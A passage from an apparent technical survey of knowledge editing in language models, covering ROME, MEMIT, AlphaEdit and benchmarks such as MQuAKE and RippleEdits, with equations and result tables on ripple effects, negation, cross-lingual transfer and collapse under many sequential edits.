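*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) gives an example of such a common part in ordinary fine-tuning. Training a model on new facts made it forget old ones, and its accuracy on them fell to 0.17. If $\Delta W$ is the change to the weights that store the facts, and $\mu$ is the direction that their keys share, the researchers replaced $\Delta W$ with

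$$\Delta W\,(I - \mu\mu^\top).$$

This removes only the part of the change that responds to inputs along $\mu$. Accuracy on the old facts rose to 1.00. After about 1,000 training steps, the same removal raised accuracy from 0.55 to 0.91, so by then some of the loss had another cause. The model in this experiment forgot facts as a side effect of learning others, whereas ROME deliberately replaces an answer. But the experiment shows that one shared component can hide many facts at once, and that removing it can restore them without changing attention.

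Other methods recover old facts without a theory of attention. According to *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026), researchers have undone edits by splitting the edited matrix into rank-one pieces, as Xie and colleagues did with attention heads, and keeping only the weaker pieces. This makes sense if the edit is concentrated in the strongest ones.

All of these methods change the weights, so they don't show whether the old fact is still accessible in the edited model as it stands. *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (2026) tests this with MEMENTO, which learns a signal to add to the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged. The signal steers the edited model towards its old answers, which suggests that edits may suppress facts but leave them recoverable. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) wrote facts into a model one after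 another. After twenty later writes, the model got some of the original facts wrong, but its probabilities still contained traces of them.

### Restraining attention during an edit

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*, measured attention weights directly to study side effects that appear when the prompt contains the edited subject. After an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to New York, a model may say that the tower's color is "New York". It may also put the Louvre in New York if the prompt first mentions the tower's new location.

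Researchers compared GPT-J's attention weights at the end of the prompt before and after a ROME edit. The more the weights had changed, the more likely the model was to give the new object where it didn't belong (correlations of 0.49 and 0.62 on the two kinds of prompt). The size and direction of the change in the activations predicted these errors much less well. When the researchers put the unedited model's attention weights back into ten neighbouring layers of the edited model, the probability of the wrong answer fell by 54% on one kind of prompt and 90% on the other. Over-attention therefore causes many of these errors.

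To reduce it, they changed how ROME searches for the value $v$ that it writes at the subject. They added a penalty to the loss:

$$\gamma \sum_{l}\sum_{h \in H_l} \mathrm{KL}\bigl(A_{l,h}\,\|\,A_{l,h}^{v}\bigr).$$

Here $A_{l,h}$ contains the attention weights of head $h$ in layer $l$ at the end of the prompt, $A_{l,h}^{v}$ contains the same weights when the layer writes $v$, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. The set $H_l$ contains only the heads that now attend to the subject more than any head in that layer did before the edit. Penalizing every head worked less well. The table shows results for 1,683 facts in GPT-J.

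| Test | No edit | ROME | ROME with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited prompt | 20.9% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Rewordings | 17.7% | 99.6% | 96.4% |
| Nearby subjects | 82.4% | 80.3% | 80.9% |
| Nearby subjects, after a mention of the edit | 62.0% | 30.4% | 49.4% |
| Other facts about the subject | 79.7% | 11.9% | 27.8% |

ROME's ordinary specificity score, in the third row, misses most of the damage because its prompts don't mention the edited subject. The penalty repaired more than half of the loss in the fourth row but less than a quarter of the loss in the last. It also weakened the edits. On reworded prompts, the new answer's average probability fell from 77% to 54%, although it usually remained more likely than the old answer.

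Nearly all edits still succeeded with the penalty, which is evidence that they don't need over-attention. But the penalty only limits the extra attention, so Wang and colleagues ran another test with 100 ROME edits in a GPT-2 model. While ROME searched for $v$, they prevented it from using the effect of $v$ on the attention weights. The search could still change what the heads copied from the subject, but it could no longer optimize $v$ to make them attend to the subject more.

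About half of the edits still gave the new answer a probability above 95%. Among the rest, the new answer was more likely than the old one in 71.4% of cases, down from 98.4% with ordinary ROME. Across both groups, the success rate was roughly 86%. The edits that weakened most tended to be those in which ordinary ROME had changed attention most (a correlation of 0.75). Some edits therefore seem to depend on drawing extra attention to the subject, but many do not.

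Even this test doesn't hold attention fixed, because a new value at the subject can change the attention weights even if the search doesn't optimize for that. A stricter test would run the edited model on the prompt used for the edit, with the unedited model's attention weights restored. Wang and colleagues did this only for prompts that measure side effects. If the edited model still gave the new answer in the stricter test, over-attention would explain much of the damage that edits do, but not why they succeed.

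## Facts that should change along with the edited fact

Suppose we edit a model to change the British prime minister from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak. The model should now say that the prime minister is married to Akshata Murty, Sunak's wife, and that Sunak leads the United Kingdom. It should not complete "The prime minister of the United Kingdom is not" with "Rishi Sunak", and it should also give the new answer in German and Hindi. The party in power should stay the same, because both men are Conservatives, but it should change if the new prime minister is Keir Starmer of the Labour Party. The standard measures of efficacy, generalization and specificity do not cover these cases.

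### Questions that chain facts together

In *MQuAKE*, Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested edits with multi-hop questions, such as the one about the prime minister's wife. They took chains of two to four facts from Wikidata, a public database, and kept only those in which GPT-J could recall every fact separately. They had ChatGPT write three questions for each chain, then replaced one or more of the chain's facts with false ones. In one case, the edits make the engineer James Watt the creator of WALL-E and move the headquarters of his employer, the University of Glasgow, to Beijing. When asked where the employer of WALL-E's creator is headquartered, the model should then answer Beijing instead of Emeryville, where Pixar is. A case counts as correct if the model gets any of its three questions right.

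The table shows results for GPT-J on 3,000 cases, edited one case at a time. In the last column, the prompt encouraged the model to write out its reasoning.

| Method | Edited facts recalled | Whole chain recalled, fact by fact | Multi-hop questions | Multi-hop, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | 100.0% | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 46.9% | 26.5% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| MEND | 73.2% | 60.4% | 8.0% | 11.7% |
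| ROME | 88.3% | 84.6% | 7.4% | 19.9% |
| MEMIT | 96.2% | 91.3% | 7.0% | 11.8% |

After MEMIT edits, the model could nearly always recall each fact in the chain but could hardly ever combine them. The comparison with the unedited model is a little unfair, since some of the true answers may have appeared in GPT-J's training data. Many news articles name the prime minister's wife, so a model can learn her name without chaining two facts. But no article says that WALL-E's creator worked for a university in Beijing, so the edited model has to combine facts.

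Writing out the reasoning did not help the unedited model, but it more than doubled ROME's score, probably because the new fact otherwise arrives too late in the network. ROME chooses its value so that "Sunak" comes out at the end of the prompt, and late attention layers copy it there. By then the signal has passed the earlier layers that retrieve facts about a person, such as his wife's name. If the model writes "Sunak", the name goes through all the layers again as ordinary text.

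An edit to the second fact in a chain faces a different obstacle. If an editor changes who the model says Sunak's wife is and then asks who is married to the British prime minister, the question doesn't contain Sunak's name. ROME's update responds to the key at the end of his name, so it may never be triggered. It therefore makes sense to score the two cases separately, as *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) does, with 240 questions that use the edited fact first and 359 that use it second.

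Zhong and colleagues' own method, MeLLo, doesn't change the model's weights. It keeps the edits in a list outside the model and prompts the model to split each question into smaller ones. After each provisional answer, it retrieves the most similar edit and prompts the model to check whether the two conflict. With MeLLo, GPT-J correctly answered 38.9% of the multi-hop questions, about as many as the unedited model had answered about the original facts.

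### Other consequences of an edit

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built a broader test called RippleEdits. It has six kinds of question, and most of them apply to the prime minister:

- **Logical generalization** covers facts that follow by a rule, for example that if Ann is Bob's sibling, Bob is Ann's.
- **Compositionality I** continues from the new object, as in the question about the prime minister's wife.
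- **Compositionality II** starts from something that leads to the subject, such as the prime minister of the country where Stonehenge stands.
- **Subject aliasing** uses another name for the subject, such as "Britain".
- **Preservation** applies when a relation can have several objects. Giving the musician Prince a new brother should not remove his sister.
- **Relation specificity** covers facts about the subject that should stay the same, such as the capital of the United Kingdom.

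Cohen and colleagues wrote templates and logical rules by hand for 54 relations and applied them to facts from Wikidata. The benchmark contains 2,000 recent facts, 1,000 false facts about random subjects and 1,000 false facts about popular ones, with about 19 to 27 questions per edit. They counted only edits that worked on the prompt used to make them, and only questions the model could answer before the edit.

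They tested MEND, ROME and MEMIT on models from GPT-2 XL to the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX. Average scores ranged from 38% to 66%. Aliases were easy, with at least 86.8% correct in every setting. The harder questions gave these results in GPT-2 XL:

| Method | Logical generalization | Compositionality I | Compositionality II | Relation specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 26.5% | 37.9% | 37.7% | 37.6% |
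| MEMIT | 29.0% | 35.3% | 39.1% | 39.1% |
| MEND | 39.1% | 17.0% | 13.6% | 34.4% |

The results in the last column are perhaps the worst, because these answers should not have changed at all. Small differences between methods mean little, since each method's score covers only the edits that succeeded with it. Park and Jo tested 100 of the popular edits on newer models in 2026 and warn against comparing such scores directly. In their tests, the number of edits included in a score ranged from 18 to 99.

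When an edit was about a popular subject, fewer of the facts that logically follow from it changed correctly. With ROME in GPT-J, the logical generalization score was 53.8% for random subjects and 5.5% for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a popular subject has more related facts that need to change, which would make facts about a prime minister hard to edit.

When an edited model gets a question about a related fact wrong, it usually avoids the question or gives a new wrong answer instead of the original one. Cohen and colleagues read 200 wrong answers from LLaMA 7B after ROME edits. They found that 20.5% gave the original answer, 45% avoided the question with words like "unknown", and 34.5% were wrong in some other way. In the last two groups, the edit had affected the related fact but had not changed it correctly.

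Putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", worked better than any of the weight edits. In LLaMA, it beat ROME by 29 points on average. A model can therefore draw many of these conclusions from a fact in its prompt, even when it can't draw them from the same fact edited into its weights.

### An edit that ignores "not"

A negated sentence is a simpler test because it requires no second fact. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, edited facts such as the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux, changing it from French to English. They made some edits with the prompt "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" and others with the same prompt ending in "is not", always with "English" as the target. They tested each kind of edit on both prompts. The model should say "English" when the test prompt matches the one used for the edit,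 but when the prompts differ, "English" contradicts the edit.

They applied nine methods descended from ROME to Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, with 2,000 edits from each of four datasets. The table shows how often Llama 3 gave the target word after MEMIT edits.

| Dataset | Edit "is", test "is" | Edit "is", test "is not" | Edit "is not", test "is not" | Edit "is not", test "is" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
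| CounterFact | 98.2% | 69.4% | 97.8% | 81.5% |
| zsRE | 95.5% | 87.0% | 94.8% | 83.5% |
| MQuAKE | 96.7% | 60.0% | 95.6% | 79.0% |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 77.5% | 6.2% | 73.7% | 43.6% |

On the first three datasets, an edit stating that Darrieux's mother tongue is not English usually makes the model answer that it is English. The other eight methods gave similar results. Liu and colleagues conclude that editing methods learn a shortcut from the subject to the answer and ignore the words between them. They compare this to adversarial attacks, in which a tiny, meaningless change to an input makes a model give whatever answer the attacker wants.

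These editors write the new value at "Darrieux", before the model has processed "is" or "is not", which explains much of the result. Both sentences receive the whole edit, and only the later tokens can make their outputs differ. A method that takes its key from the full request, as ALOE does, could at least distinguish the two sentences.

Liu and colleagues overstate their results when they say that all the methods collapse on all the datasets. On Wiki-Counterfact, Llama 3 completed "is not" with the target word in only 4% to 8% of cases after a positive edit. The edits on this dataset were also weaker, but not nearly enough to explain such a drop. Language models also handle negation badly in general, and the main results don't show how often the unedited models completed "is not" with the old answer, so some of the failures may have existed before the edit.

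In a second test, which avoids negation, Liu and colleagues asked the edited models whether statements such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English" were true or false. After MEMIT edits to CounterFact facts, Qwen2.5 completed 93.4% of the original prompts with the new answer but labeled only 37.3% of the statements true. Guessing would have given 50%, so the model tended to label the edited facts false.

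### Why small updates do not follow logic

In *Dynamics Reveals Structure*, Chang, Mucsányi and Oh (2026) give a mathematical reason why editing one fact doesn't automatically change the facts that follow from it. They question the "linear propagation assumption" that a small weight change which teaches a model one fact will also teach it that fact's logical consequences.

Let $s(q)$ be the model's score for a statement $q$, and let $\phi_q$ be the gradient of that score with respect to the weights. A small change $\Delta\theta$ to the weights then changes the score by about

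$$\Delta s(q) \approx \phi_q \cdot \Delta\theta.$$

If $q$ becomes more likely, its negation $\neg q$ should become less likely by the same amount. For this to hold for every small update, the two gradients must be exactly opposite, $\phi_{\neg q} = -\phi_q$, with a cosine of −1. Chang and colleagues found a cosine of about 0.85 in Qwen3 and OLMo 3 models. If both gradients have length 1, a step of 0.1 along $\phi_q$ raises the score of "The prime minister is Sunak" by 0.1 and also raises the score of "The prime minister is not Sunak" by about 0.085.

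They took these gradients only over the model's last block and output matrix, while ROME and MEMIT edit earlier layers. However, *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) had already proposed the similarity between two facts' gradients as an indicator of whether an edit to one would spread to the other.

Better training might turn the gradients of negated sentences around, but multi-hop questions raise a deeper problem. To conclude that Murty is married to the prime minister, a model has to combine "Sunak is prime minister" and "Murty is married to Sunak". Chang and colleagues prove that any consistent rule for building the gradient of "$p$ and $q$" from the gradients of $p$ and $q$ must be bilinear, meaning linear in each of the two. Call this rule $B$. Since "$p$ and $p$" means the same as $p$, we need

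$$B(\phi_p, \phi_p) = \phi_p \qquad\text{and}\qquad B(-\phi_p, -\phi_p) = -\phi_p,$$

where the second equation is the same requirement for "not $p$". But in a bilinear rule the two minus signs cancel, so both left-hand sides are equal. Then $\phi_p = -\phi_p$, which is possible only if $\phi_p$ is zero, and in that case no small update can change the score of $p$ at all.

The argument concerns only what happens automatically for every small update. Chang and colleagues point out that a carefully chosen update, or one too large for the linear approximation to hold, could still have the right consequences. For example, an editor might include the negated and reversed sentences in the edit, but someone has to list those sentences first.

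### Models in which edits do spread

Edits can spread well if the model has learned relations in a suitable form. In *Bilinear Representation Mitigates Reversal Curse and Enables Consistent Model Editing*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch on facts about 1,000 invented families, using eight relations such as "husband" and "daughter". For half of the families, they left out every fact about who someone's father or mother was. A model could infer these from the reverse facts about sons and daughters, but language models often fail to do this, a weakness called the reversal curse.

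All 27 models learned the training facts perfectly. Some of those trained with strong weight decay, which pushes the weights towards zero, also got nearly all of the missing facts right. To find out what these models had in common, Kim and colleagues tested several formulas for how the activations represent a relation. The best was a bilinear one,

$$f_r(s, o) = s^\top M_r\, o,$$

where $s$ and $o$ are the activations for the subject and object and $M_r$ is a matrix for the relation. The score should be 1 for a true fact and 0 for a false one. Reversing a relation is easy in this form, because $s^\top M_r\, o = o^\top M_r^\top s$. If $M$ represents "is led by" and links the United Kingdom to Sunak, its transpose represents "leads" and links Sunak to the United Kingdom. Multiplying two matrices chains their relations, so the matrices for "mother" and "husband" give one for "father".

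In a model that had overcome the reversal curse, the formula identified the right person over 95% of the time in the middle layers, and the transposed and multiplied matrices also worked well. Formulas that represented a relation as a fixed shift or a linear map were right about a third of the time, which is close to chance. In a model that still had the curse, none of the formulas worked well.

The researchers then fine-tuned one feed-forward layer to change the model's answer for who a woman's husband was, and checked whether the model also named her as the new husband's wife and her children as his. The edit nearly always succeeded, whether or not the model had the bilinear form. The related facts changed too in models that had this form, but almost never in those that lacked it. Across models, the accuracy of the bilinear formula explained 93.9% of the variation in how well edits spread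 to related facts. The best layers to edit were 1 to 4, although the structure was clearest in layers 6 to 9. Hase and colleagues found a similar mismatch in their tests of causal tracing.

This doesn't contradict the proof about negation and conjunction, because Kim and colleagues' formula describes activations, not gradients, their edits took more than one small step, and their families contain no negated facts. The correlation doesn't prove that the bilinear form causes edits to spread, since a model that has learned the rules of family relations might show both. The models had 206 million parameters and were trained only on tidy family facts. Kim and colleagues don't know whether large language models represent any relations this way.

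There is more evidence about large models for a simpler form. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, asked whether a single linear map per relation could take the place of all the layers between the subject's activation $s$ and the answer:

$$o \approx \beta W_r s + b_r.$$

They estimated $W_r$ and $b_r$ from eight examples, by averaging how the model's final activation responds to small changes in $s$, and $\beta$ corrects for a tendency to underestimate the response. The map gave the same answer as the model for most subjects in 48% of the 47 relations they tested, including the instrument a musician plays. GPT-J could name the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method matched its answers for that relation more than 6% of the time. The relations that fit worst mostly had names of people or companies as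 answers, so "prime minister" is probably among them.

Even when the map fits, an edit may not change related facts. Hernandez and colleagues inverted the map to calculate how to change $s$ so that the model would give a different answer, for instance that Miles Davis played the guitar. But every relation has its own map. Suppose that the map for "prime minister" depends on one coordinate of the activation for the United Kingdom and the map for "governing party" depends on another. If an edit changes only the first coordinate, so that the model names Starmer instead of Johnson as prime minister, the model will still name the Conservatives as the governing party.

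### The same fact in another language

Completing the German sentence "Der Premierminister des Vereinigten Königreichs ist" requires the same fact as completing the English one, and no reasoning. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, edited CounterFact facts in English and tested them in four other languages. With AlphaEdit in Llama 3.1 8B, the new answer became more likely than the old one for 97.0% of the facts in English, 89.6% in German, 58.7% in Hindi, 57.9% in Chinese and 54.1% in Urdu. Their ROME results are harder to interpret because only 50.8% of those edits succeeded even in English.

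They traced the loss to two causes. Let $r_1$ be the change that the edit writes at the English subject, and let $r_2$ be the change that a separate edit in German would write at the German subject. The German sentence receives only a share $\alpha$ of the English edit, which is ROME's share $s(x)$ for the German key. It therefore gets $\alpha r_1$ when it needs $r_2$. If we split $r_2$ into a part along $r_1$ and a part $r_2^\perp$ perpendicular to it, so that $r_2 = \gamma r_1 + r_2^\perp$, the relative error is

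$$\frac{\lVert r_2 - \alpha r_1\rVert^2}{\lVert r_1\rVert^2} = (\gamma - \alpha)^2 + \frac{\lVert r_2^\perp\rVert^2}{\lVert r_1\rVert^2}.$$

For German at layer 20, the average values were $\alpha = 0.212$, $\gamma = 0.470$ and 0.913 for the relative length of $r_2^\perp$. The two terms are then 0.067 and 0.834, so about 93% of the error comes from the direction. Increasing the share of the English edit cannot supply the perpendicular part. Even when the best layer was chosen separately for each of 82 facts, the relative length of the perpendicular part was still between 0.77 and 0.80.

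Verma and colleagues then trained layers 16 to 25 to give the same subject similar activations in different languages. This greatly increased the share that other languages received from ROME edits, but it hardly changed the mismatch in direction:

| Language | Share $\alpha$, before → after | Perpendicular part, before → after | Edits that worked, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.212 → 0.858 | 0.913 → 0.861 | 72.6% → 61.2% |
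| Hindi | 0.025 → 0.618 | 0.901 → 0.952 | 49.6% → 50.2% |
| Urdu | 0.015 → 0.517 | 0.882 → 0.941 | 46.7% → 59.2% |
| Chinese | 0.086 → 0.579 | 0.966 → 0.960 | 33.6% → 39.5% |

The formula gives $\gamma$ as the best share. After the training, $\gamma$ was between 0.22 and 0.49, so the share was too high in all four languages. The training also lowered accuracy on a multilingual test of sentence understanding by 4 to 8 points.

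The size of the geometric error only weakly predicted how much worse an English edit did than one made in the other language (correlation 0.10 to 0.22). One reason may be that many different vectors can produce the same answer. The search for $r_2$ finds only one of them, so an English edit in a different direction may still work, as it often did in German. For now, an editor who wants a correction to hold in Hindi should also make it in Hindi and test it there.

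### Which other beliefs should change?

All these tests require knowing what should follow from an edit. In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024), Hase, Hofweber and colleagues argue that this is often undefined. Philosophers have long studied how a rational person should revise their beliefs after learning something new, and editing researchers have adopted the same goal without solving the problem. The paper lists twelve open problems, including that an edit may have many unknown consequences. Some of the claims that researchers have edited are also too vague to have clear consequences, such as the claim that half of Americans live "paycheck to paycheck".

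Suppose we edit a language model to change the UK prime minister from Boris Johnson to Keir Starmer. The edit alone doesn't determine which party is in power, because Labour may have won an election, Starmer may have joined the Conservatives, or the two parties may have formed a coalition. A Labour victory seems the most likely, but only because of other things we believe about British politics.

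This problem is worse when the edit introduces a false fact. James Watt died in 1819, so if he created WALL-E, either the film is two centuries old or its creator is a different James Watt. MQuAKE's expected answer, "Beijing", requires keeping Watt's employer and ignoring the dates. A model that reasonably treated the creator as a different man, and so didn't answer "Beijing", would be marked wrong.

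Editing methods still did badly on real changes, where we know which other facts should change. *MQuAKE* has a second dataset of 1,868 cases based on changes in Wikidata between April 2021 and April 2023, including the change of British prime minister from Johnson to Sunak. After ROME edits, GPT-J recalled all of the new facts, but its accuracy on the multi-hop questions fell from 34.3% to 0.3%. MEND did best, with 16.0%. Negated and translated sentences also have clear right answers, even when the edited fact is invented. The objection is a good reason to distrust some of the questions about invented facts, but it can't explain most of the failures.

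## Thousands of edits to the same layers

An election can make hundreds of facts outdated at once, and a model in daily use would need corrections every week. Researchers often test an edit on its own and restore the original model before making the next one. If the edits stay in place, each new edit changes layers that earlier edits have modified.

### Many facts in one update

ROME forces a layer to produce one new value for one key. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended the method to thousands of facts at a time and called the result MEMIT. Let the columns of $K_0$ be the keys a layer already stores and the columns of $V_0$ their values. Let $K_1$ and $V_1$ hold the keys and values of the new facts. MEMIT looks for the matrix that fits both sets as closely as possible:

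$$W' = \arg\min_{\hat W}\ \lVert \hat W K_0 - V_0\rVert^2 + \lVert \hat W K_1 - V_1\rVert^2.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $W'(K_0K_0^\top + K_1K_1^\top) = V_0K_0^\top + V_1K_1^\top$. As in ROME, the derivation assumes that the original $W$ was the best fit to the stored pairs, so $WK_0K_0^\top = V_0K_0^\top$. Subtracting this equation and writing $C_0$ for $K_0K_0^\top$ leaves

$$\Delta = W' - W = (V_1 - WK_1)\,K_1^\top\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^\top)^{-1}.$$

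*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains that ROME requires the edited matrix to store the new fact exactly, while MEMIT only minimizes the error. In the small example used for ROME, with $C = \text{diag}(4,1)$ and $k = (1,1)$, MEMIT's update is ROME's multiplied by $1.25/2.25 = 0.56$. It sends the key to $(2.11, 1)$ instead of the desired $(3,1)$, but does only 56% as much damage to the stored keys.

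Meng and colleagues estimated $C_0$ from a sample of text, as in ROME. But they multiplied the average of $kk^\top$ by a constant, typically 15,000, as though the layer stored that many keys. A larger constant protects old facts better but weakens the edits.

MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers. In GPT-J, causal tracing pointed to feed-forward layers 3 to 8, counting from 0. For each fact, the researchers first searched for a change to the activation after layer 8, at the subject's last token, that would make the model give the new answer. They then edited layer 3 to supply a sixth of this change, layer 4 to supply a fifth of the remainder, and so on until layer 8 supplied the rest. They recomputed the activations after editing each layer, because a change in one layer alters the keys in the next.

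The table shows the results of 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J.

| Method | Edited prompts | Rewordings | Nearby subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 15.2% | 17.7% | 83.5% |
| MEND | 15.7% | 18.5% | 83.0% |
| ROME | 50.2% | 50.4% | 50.2% |
| MEMIT | 98.9% | 88.6% | 73.7% |

MEND left the model almost unchanged. ROME scored at chance on measures that compare how likely the model finds two words, so its edits had probably destroyed the model. But ROME made its edits one after another, while MEMIT made all of its edits in a single update, so the comparison doesn't show how MEMIT would do if it added the 10,000 facts one at a time.

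### Gradual damage, then collapse

Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, made CounterFact edits to GPT-2 XL and GPT-J one at a time, each about a different subject, and tested the models as the edits accumulated. With ROME, almost every new edit worked at first, but the models slowly forgot earlier edits, gave more wrong answers about nearby subjects and got worse at tasks such as judging the sentiment of a film review. After between 100 and 1,000 edits, a single edit made the model forget nearly everything, and further edits began to fail.

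With ROME, the edit that triggered this collapse did the same damage when Gupta and colleagues made it first, on a fresh model. On average, such an edit moved the layer's weights about 400 times as far as a normal one. *Rebuilding ROME* later traced these large updates to the mismatch of keys in ROME's published code, so a programming error partly caused the sudden collapse.

MEMIT's collapse had another cause. In GPT-J, it came after about 1,400 edits, and the edit that triggered it was harmless when made on the unedited model. The weights of the edited layers had moved steadily away from their original values, and the distance jumped at the collapse. Gupta and colleagues suggest that layers are tuned to each other during training, and that an edited layer eventually differs so much from the original that later layers can no longer use its output. The measurements fit this explanation, but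 a damaged layer's weights would also be far from their original values if something else had caused the damage.

Edits to unrelated subjects can interfere because their keys overlap, so each subject receives a share $s(x)$ of the other's edit. Suppose each of 1,000 edits changes the output for an unrelated fact by 1% of a full edit, too little for a test of a single edit to detect. If the changes point in unrelated directions, they partly cancel, and their sum is about $0.01 \times \sqrt{1000} = 0.32$ of a full edit. If they all point the same way, the sum is 10 full edits. How fast a model deteriorates therefore depends on the number of edits and on how much the facts have in common in that layer.

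### Ordinary questions and free answers

Gupta and colleagues also found that whether an edit worked could depend on the format of the prompt. After they edited GPT-2 XL to answer a question about Martha Neumark's date of birth with 1904, it completed "Martha Neumark was born on" with a date in 1869. About 70% of the edits that worked on questions from zsRE failed in this way.

In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) examined how much such details of testing matter. They collected 19,249 questions from three standard question-answering datasets, edited models to correct the models' wrong answers, and scored each edit in two ways. The usual test in editing research asks the question exactly as it was worded in the edit. As the model predicts each token, the test supplies the right answer's earlier tokens, a practice called teacher forcing. It stops the output at the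 length of the right answer and calculates the share of tokens that match.

Suppose the right answer is "Horacio Coppola", with one token per name, and the model starts with "Walter". With teacher forcing, the model receives "Horacio" anyway, predicts "Coppola" and scores 50%. A user would have received a wrong name. In the new test, the prompt includes instructions, the model continues from its own words until it stops naturally, and another language model judges whether the answer is correct.

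Averaged over methods and models, the success rate on these questions fell from 95.6% in the old test to 38.9% in the new one. The rate also fell on zsRE, from 95.6% to 43.8%, and on CounterFact, from 96.5% to 55.7%, so the questions themselves were not the main reason. These averages include GRACE and WISE, two methods that store edits in added modules. GRACE scored below 4% everywhere in the new test, while ROME scored 87.7% on CounterFact in Llama 3 8B.

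Yang and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B on 3,000 of their own questions to find out which changes mattered. Each row of the table adds one change to the row above.

| Test | ROME | MEMIT | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old test | 98.5% | 96.5% | 90.8% |
| Instructions in the prompt | 93.0% | 90.7% | 83.8% |
| Model continues from its own words | 85.1% | 78.6% | 59.2% |
| Language model as judge | 78.3% | 70.4% | 48.2% |
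| Model stops by itself | 55.6% | 52.9% | 10.8% |

The last change lowers the measured success rate the most. One edited model gave the right date for April Fools' Day and then added that it "ends at noon on April 2nd". Another kept repeating "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen". A user would be unhappy with both answers, but the second model did produce the new fact. Models without training in conversation often keep generating text after an answer even when unedited, so this row probably overstates how often the edit itself failed.

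The results were far worse when the edits accumulated. After 1,000 edits made one at a time, ROME's success rate in the new test was 0.1% in all three models, and MEMIT's was at most 0.2%. The average over all methods was 9.3%, and a form of fine-tuning did much better than the others. GRACE preserved every unrelated answer but made only about 2% of the corrections. Yang and colleagues used the repaired version of ROME, so the old programming error can't explain its failure.

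MEMIT did better when more edits were made at once, but even with all 1,000 in a single update, its success rate stayed below 30%. In a smaller test, Llama 3 8B received five batches of 20 edits with MEMIT. The first batch worked well at first, but its success rate fell sharply as more batches were added. The later batches worked less well from the start.

### Keeping the update away from stored keys

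MEMIT trades damage to old facts against success on new ones. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, try to avoid the trade by allowing only updates that have no effect on the stored keys. They multiply the update by a projection matrix $P$ that sends all of these keys to zero. If $PK_0 = 0$, then

$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0 + \Delta P K_0 = WK_0,$$

so the layer's output for every key in $K_0$ stays the same, however large $\Delta$ is. With the old facts protected in this way, Fang and colleagues can drop them from the objective and minimize

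$$\lVert (W + \Delta P)K_1 - V_1\rVert^2 + \lVert \Delta P\rVert^2 + \lVert \Delta P K_p\rVert^2.$$

The first term fits the new facts, and the second keeps the update small. The third penalizes disturbing earlier edits, whose keys are stored in the matrix $K_p$.

To build $P$, Fang and colleagues took keys from 100,000 Wikipedia facts and computed the eigenvectors of $K_0K_0^\top$. Each eigenvalue is the sum of the squared components of the sampled keys along its eigenvector. An eigenvalue of zero means that no sampled key has any component in that direction. In practice the eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero, so the team treated those up to 0.01 as zero. $P$ keeps only the directions with these eigenvalues.

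The guarantee is therefore approximate even for the sampled keys. The cut-off is needed because each key is only several thousand numbers long, so 100,000 keys will normally have components in every direction, leaving none free for an edit.

The small example shows the cost of calling a direction negligible. Its eigenvalues are 4, for the common key $(1,0)$, and 1, for the rare key $(0,1)$. Suppose that the cut-off lies between them, so that $P$ keeps only the second coordinate. If we ignore the terms that limit the update's size, the edit that sends $(1,1)$ to $(3,1)$ is now

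$$W' = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 2\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The output for the common key doesn't move, whereas ROME moved it by 0.4. But the output for the rare key moves by 2, compared with 1.6 for ROME. A real cut-off of 0.01 is much stricter, but the same thing happens to any fact whose key lies mostly in directions the sample hardly uses.

For a key $x$ outside the sample, the edit changes the output by $\Delta Px$, which is guaranteed to be zero only if $x$ also has no component in the permitted directions. Fang and colleagues compute $P$ once, from the unedited model, but edits to earlier layers alter the inputs to later layers and so can change their keys.

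### Repeating and extending the AlphaEdit tests

In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (June 2026), Suresh and Hariharan repeated the main experiment with the published code. The table gives the scores for Llama 3 8B after 2,000 CounterFact edits, made in batches of 100.

| Method | Edited prompts | Rewordings | Nearby subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 7.9% | 10.6% | 89.5% |
| MEMIT | 65.7% | 64.7% | 51.6% |
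| AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 94.2% | 67.9% |
| AlphaEdit, repeated | 99.3% | 93.4% | 69.0% |

The repeated scores closely match the originals, as they also did for GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. But the edits still removed more than a fifth of the correct answers about nearby subjects, so the projection must not have protected the keys for many of those subjects.

Suresh and Hariharan could not reproduce the quality of the edited models' writing. Llama 3 scored 3.4 instead of the original 32.4 on how well its texts matched reference texts. Part of the problem was a function in the published code that handled prompts of different lengths badly, which also lowered the unedited model's score. Replacing the function brought the unedited models closer to the published figures, but the edited ones still wrote incoherent text. They don't know whether another programming error or the edits caused this. If the edits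 did, a model can choose the right word out of two 99% of the time and still be unable to write coherent text.

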